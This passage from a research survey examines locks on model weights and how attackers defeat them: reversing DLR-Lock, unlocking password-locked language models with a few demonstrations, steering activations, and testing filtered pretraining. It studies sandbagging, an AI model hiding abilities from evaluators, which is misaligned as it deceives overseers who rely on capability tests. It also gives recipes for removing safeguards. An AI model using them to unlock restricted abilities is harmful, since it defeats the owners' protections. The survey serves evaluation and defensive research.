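Another experiment suggests better tuning might help the attacker. On a 1.7-billion-weight model, Sakamoto and colleagues varied the length of the chains from 142 layers down to one. Longer chains made each step slower, but the final loss was about the same at every length. They attribute the worse loss to a mismatch between the new blocks and the usual training recipe, and an attacker can change the recipe. Distillation may also have lost something useful that no recipe would restore.

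### Reversing the lock once for many users

An attacker can also reverse the owner's procedure by distilling each chain into an ordinary feed-forward block, then fine-tune the result with the usual resources. This reverse distillation avoids the lock's main obstacle because the attacker only has to run the locked model, which the owner made efficient to run.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the successful setting that used the least compute took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ to make the lock. That is about 50 times the compute of one full fine-tuning run on the original. Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that the best strategy depends on the attacker's budget.

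| Attacker's budget | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Enough to pre-train or fully distill a comparable model | Make a new model |
| At least what the lock cost to make, with several tasks in mind | Reverse the lock, then fine-tune |
| Less than that, or only one task | Fine-tune the locked model directly |

For a model this small, almost anyone could do what the middle row describes. At the measured step times, a 5,000-step run with compiled code on an H100 takes about 16 minutes with the original model and 83 with the locked one. Fifty runs on the original would take about 13 hours, and running the locked model as the teacher would add about 9. Reversing the lock on Qwen3-0.6B would therefore take roughly a day on one H100, which would save time for an attacker who expected to make more than about 20 full runs.

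It also has to happen only once. If one person reverses the lock and publishes the result, everyone else can download it. When K fine-tuning runs share the cost, each costs about

1 + 50/K

times as much as a run on the original. The figure is 51 for a single run, 6 for ten runs and 1.05 for a thousand. A popular model would attract far more than a thousand, so the lock's protection would last only until somebody shared a good recovered copy.

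Data is one obstacle to recovery, because reverse distillation needs a lot of text, though no labels. It works best with text like that used to make the lock. Sakamoto and colleagues compared three sources after 10 billion tokens each. Perplexity was still improving with all three, and had reached 15.20 with Nemotron-CC (the web text they had used for the lock), 15.70 with a cleaned version of C4 (another web collection), and 16.05 with raw C4.

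That is a fairly small penalty for using the wrong text, and the test sample apparently came from Nemotron-CC, which would favour the first result. Nemotron-CC is also public, so an owner would need to make the lock with private text to get even this advantage. The penalty might be larger for a model trained on specialised private data, such as medical records, because web text is a poor substitute for it.

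Sakamoto and colleagues give another reason to expect recovery to be difficult. In the second phase of locking, the chains adjust to cancel one another's errors, so an individual chain may no longer match any function an ordinary block can compute. If so, the attacker can't tell from each block's error how close the recovery is. The tests measured how well the recovered models predict text, but not how well they fine-tune, and they didn't cover an attacker who reverses only some of the blocks.

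### What a small dataset is worth

Most of these experiments give the attacker a steady supply of fresh text, but Sakamoto and colleagues also tested an attacker limited to 1 million or 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, which the model was trained on repeatedly. At the same learning rate, the locked model's best loss was about 0.12 higher than the original's with either amount, or about 13% higher perplexity. With 5 million tokens of computer code, the two models' best losses were the same within the noise, so the lock took away almost none of the attacker's gain.

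The only test with class labels used SST-2, a collection of sentences marked as positive or negative. Each training step used 32 sentences, so multiplying the number of steps needed to reach 90% accuracy by 32 gives the number of labelled examples the model saw, counting repeats.

| Model size | Original | Locked | Extra time for the locked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 185 steps, 5,920 labels | 191 steps, 6,112 labels | 29 times |
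| 1.7B | 29 steps, 928 labels | 29 steps, 928 labels | 21 times |
| 8B | 174 steps, 5,568 labels | 164 steps, 5,248 labels | 15 times |

The lock made almost no difference to the number of labels needed. At these budgets L(n) is close to zero, and the attacker loses only time. The delay is a weak deterrent on such a short job. Judging by the uncompiled step times for Qwen3-0.6B, 191 steps on the smallest locked model would take about half an hour. Sakamoto and colleagues expected little resistance here because a pre-trained model already separates positive from negative sentences fairly well, which leaves little for fine-tuning to change.

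These figures don't measure the attacker's gain, because the experiments include no model trained from scratch on the same labels and no other public model. They also don't vary the number of labelled examples. A network trained from scratch on 928 sentences would probably fall well short of 90%, so the gain over that baseline would be large. But many free models can already judge whether a sentence is positive, so an attacker with that task doesn't need the locked one. The gain is more likely to be real on a task that public models do badly. An attacker with a few hundred labels for such a task would need only a short fine-tuning run, and DLR-Lock adds the least cost to short runs.

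## Password-locked language models: when a few examples are enough

A password-locked language model does a task well when the prompt contains a secret phrase and badly when it doesn't. Like ModelLock, it is a key lock, but its key is text instead of an image trigger. Unlike DLR-Lock, a password lock doesn't slow training, and an attacker who can fine-tune the model often needs only one good example to get past it.

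Most researchers who build password-locked models do so to study hidden abilities, rather than to protect a model from theft. AI developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and a model could pass such a test by not displaying an ability it has. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. *Password-locked models*, a post from the research group Redwood Research, gives two reasons to study sandbagging with passwords: to check how well tests work on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do. An evaluator who wants to bring out a hidden ability has the same problem as a thief who wants to use a locked model, so the results apply to both.

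### Hiding an ability on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as a translation request with a dictionary attached, doesn't count. The ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

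To hide an ability, they collect answers to the same problems from a strong model and a weak one, then fine-tune a model on two kinds of example:

problem → weak answer

password + problem + password → strong answer.

For programming, the locked model was a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion weights, and the weak answers came from the much less capable Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four fifths of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, presumably so that the model would respond only to the correct password and not to any odd addition.

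### Unlocking with demonstrations

The attacker in these experiments has the weights but not the password, and fine-tunes the model on good answers to ordinary prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on four tasks and found that making many passes over the same few examples worked best.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Source of demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Close to the accuracy with the password, after very few examples |
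| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | The same |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Reference explanations | Fast improvement that stopped well short |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 15,439 | Correct answers | Most of the accuracy, after a few hundred examples |

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because its answers are short. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, and a network can easily memorise it, whereas a complete program carries much more information about how the network should behave.

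The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. A locked model trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below its own accuracy with the password, and extra demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens one of Anthropic's published safety tests, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

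The task of explaining mistakes shows another limit. The strong answers there came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well. This made it better than a model could get by imitating the reference explanations. Training the locked model on demonstrations from the strong model brought it close to full accuracy, but an attacker wouldn't normally have those demonstrations.

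Sometimes almost any further training weakened the lock. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised accuracy. This effect was too small to explain the main results, but the researchers found a reliable remedy for it only on MMLU.

### Unlocking one subject with examples from another

An attacker may have no good answers for the task they care about, so Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one subject or difficulty level and tested them on the others. In mathematics, this worked as well as using demonstrations from every category. Results on MMLU varied by subject but were usually good. When a single model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either task helped unlock the other.

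More surprisingly, this still worked when each subject had its own password. But those locks were worse to begin with, since the models did better without a password, and worse with one, than models locked with a single password. The difference was largest when the subjects were hard to tell apart.

The researchers also tried a lock without a password, in which the model solved problems well in English and badly in Spanish. A few correct Spanish solutions were enough to unlock it, although the model had seen no good Spanish solutions during locking.

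If an owner locks several subjects, fine-tuning on good answers in one will therefore probably weaken the lock on the others. The attacker may then need no labels for the task they care about, as with TransNTL. Demonstrations from a subject that the owner never locked are less useful. When Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out of the lock's training and then fine-tuned the model on that subject, the attack wasn't very effective, because the lock had spread there too.

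### When nobody can write a good answer

Demonstrations may not exist if the hidden ability is beyond what people can do. An attacker might still recognise a good answer, for example by running a program to see whether it passes its tests. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for this case. In one, expert iteration, the locked model writes 640 answers, and the attacker keeps the 64 best and trains the model on them before it writes the next batch. Over fifty rounds, the attacker needs a way to mark 32,000 answers.

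This training recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It recovered much less in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a right answer to learn from. When the locked model produced only random text, training never recovered the hidden ability.

Reinforcement learning quickly gets harder as correct answers become rarer. If one answer in a thousand is right, a round of 640 has about a 47% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If one in 100,000 is right, all 32,000 answers together have only a 27% chance. A few mediocre demonstrations can get the process started. In the experiments, fine-tuning on some before reinforcement learning often gave high accuracy in fewer steps.

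### Hidden abilities and absent ones

With image classifiers, more labels help the attacker because the network has to learn or relearn the task. A password-locked model can already do the task, so the attacker's examples only have to change the rule it has learned about when to do it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the difference in bits. Before the model trains on example i, the surprise at the right answer is ℓᵢ = −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. If L_test is the average surprise on new examples after training, the information that the model absorbed from n examples is

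EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test), summed over the n examples.

Suppose two models, one with a hidden ability and one without it, both guess on four-option questions, so a test before training can't tell them apart. The surprisal of the correct answer starts at 2 bits for both, and training lowers it steadily to 0.2, over 10 examples for the model with the hidden ability and 1,000 for the other. In both cases, surprisal during training averages 0.9 bits above its final value, so the first model absorbs 9 bits from its examples and the second absorbs 900.

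*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real language models on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and a single example often unlocked much of a model's maximum performance. But Donoway and colleagues warn that an early jump in performance can also come from learning the format of the answers, so quick improvement doesn't by itself prove that an ability was hidden.

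The number of weights trained can be tiny too. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. In a model with 7 billion weights, 10,000 is about one in 700,000.

The same few examples do little for a model that lacks the ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on as few as 29 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The version with 32 billion weights became substantially better at reasoning, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion improved slightly or got worse.

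A password lock might be weak only because researchers add it at the end of training. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of four digits. Without the password, the networks had to treat half of the functions as doing nothing. Networks that learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that learned it afterwards, but a small number of demonstrations still unlocked them all.

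### What the attacker gains

In programming and mathematics, the locked model does nearly as well as the unlocked one after a few demonstrations, so the loss L(n) is close to zero. On MMLU this takes a few hundred examples, and in explaining mistakes, training on the reference explanations never brings the locked model that close. Where the loss is close to zero, the gain G(n) is nearly as large as the attacker would get from the unlocked model. That gain is large if the alternative is training from scratch, because a network trained on only four programs, or even 512, would write nothing that works, and one trained on a few hundred exam answers would be guessing. These studies didn't include that comparison, but the result isn't in much doubt.

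With small photographs, an attacker who had thousands of labels could often do without the locked model. That isn't feasible for a general language model, because pre-training on billions or trillions of words is worth far more, in effective data transferred, than any set of demonstrations an attacker could collect.

As with ModelLock, the attacker's gain in these experiments could still be small, because anyone could fine-tune the public DeepSeek model on the same demonstrations. The gain would probably be large for a stolen copy of a leading company's private model.

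An owner could combine a password with a lock that resists fine-tuning, though Greenblatt and colleagues didn't test this. DLR-Lock looks like a poor choice, since it adds so little to the resources a short fine-tuning run needs. A lock like SOPHON might delay the attack for longer, at least until the attacker found the right optimiser.

### Finding the switch inside the model

Fine-tuning is still the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Another approach leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers passing between the model's layers while it runs. This approach failed on password-locked models in a 2025 benchmark, but Le, Tan and Williams-King got it to work in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026).

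They record a layer's internal numbers h when the model is answering well and when it is answering badly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. They then replace the part of h that lies along v with a fixed value t, taken from the good answers:

h − (h·v)·v + t·v.

In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the value along v was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when the password was present. As the value was raised from −28, accuracy stayed low until about 31, which is about 61% of the way to 68, and then jumped. This explains why simpler methods failed. Setting the value to zero moved it only 29% of the way and recovered 26% of the lost accuracy, while setting it to 68 recovered nearly all of it.

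Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, matching fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of good and bad runs were enough to find the direction, and a direction found on school science questions also worked on other subjects. On three models released with the 2025 benchmark, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

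These results don't show that an attacker without the password could unlock a model this way, because in the main tests Le and colleagues got the good runs by entering the real password. They say that a few examples of honest answers would also work, but an attacker who had good answers could simply fine-tune the model on them. The method is more useful as evidence of how simple the lock is. In the models they studied, a password seems to operate something close to a single switch, which helps explain why one demonstration can be enough.

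The method failed on models with an extra protection called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal numbers whenever it handles a prohibited subject.

### Locket: selling features without passwords

Some companies might want to use this kind of lock commercially, for example to charge separately for mathematics or programming. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) argues that passwords are a bad way to do this because customers can share them, and outsiders can guess them or extract them from the weights. Every new feature or customer also needs more fine-tuning, which can damage the rest of the model or undo earlier locks. In the paper's experiments, a model with password locks on both mathematics and database queries still scored 0.35 on mathematics, compared with 0.40 before locking.

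Locket keeps the base model unchanged and trains a LoRA adapter for each feature that makes the model refuse requests needing that feature. Each adapter has about 1.7% as many weights as the model. When a customer logs in, the provider attaches the adapters for the features the customer hasn't paid for. Attaching several adapters can make the model refuse every request, so Locket limits their combined strength in each layer to that of the strongest single adapter.

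To block prompts designed to get round the refusal, He and colleagues also search during training for small changes to the model's internal numbers that would make it answer anyway, and train the adapter to refuse despite them. With mathematics locked, four kinds of attack got past the password lock in 57% to 95% of attempts and past Locket in 0% to 5%. The researchers counted any reply without refusal words such as "sorry" as a success, so a successful attack didn't necessarily produce a correct answer. The comparison also slightly favours Locket, because Greenblatt and colleagues didn't design the password method to withstand such prompts.

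Locket doesn't cover an attacker who can use the weights freely. He et al. acknowledge that fine-tuning can reactivate locked features, but they exclude it because their customers can only send prompts. The strongest attacker they consider has a copy of the locked model but uses it only to develop prompts for the provider's version. Someone who stole the base model could leave off the adapters and use every feature without any labelled data. If the stolen copy had the adapters merged in, a few demonstrations would probably be enough to restore the locked features, since the model still has the underlying ability. Locket still looks like a clear improvement on passwords for a company that keeps its weights secure.

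### Models that never learned the material

An owner who plans to publish the weights can instead try to keep the model from learning the ability in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about a hazardous subject from the training data before pre-training, and saw no damage to unrelated abilities. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 steps. That is as much text as 600,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens each.

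Earlier protections, which developers add after pre-training, typically fail within a few hundred fine-tuning steps. Circuit breaking had stopped Le and colleagues, but here it quickly became ineffective, even when the fine-tuning text was unrelated to the subject. Such text did not affect filtered models, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to release.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pre-trained models on filtered text and also regularly adjusted them to make them worse at predicting the unwanted material, which in their tests was medical writing. To bring a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone.

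Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the explanation for the *Deep Ignorance* results. They rescaled some of the weights in the published models without changing any outputs, then fine-tuned for 293 steps. The table gives accuracy on test questions left out of the fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
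|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed more than half of the gap and could also make the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an attacker accounts for scale.

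That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment. It used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which copes better with rescaled weights, and ran for a small fraction of the 10,000 steps in the original test. The questions were also multiple-choice, and O'Brien and colleagues had found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard version of the test. Some of what the models learned in 293 steps may have been how to take the test. The experiment does show that slow recovery under one attack doesn't prove the knowledge is missing, and that anyone testing a filtered model should try rescaling it first.

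Filtering keeps L(n) large at budgets far above those that break a password lock. But it protects only the filtered model, so an attacker who can download a comparable unfiltered model has no reason to attack the filtered one. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, such as results from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could read the results directly, so the model would probably add little.
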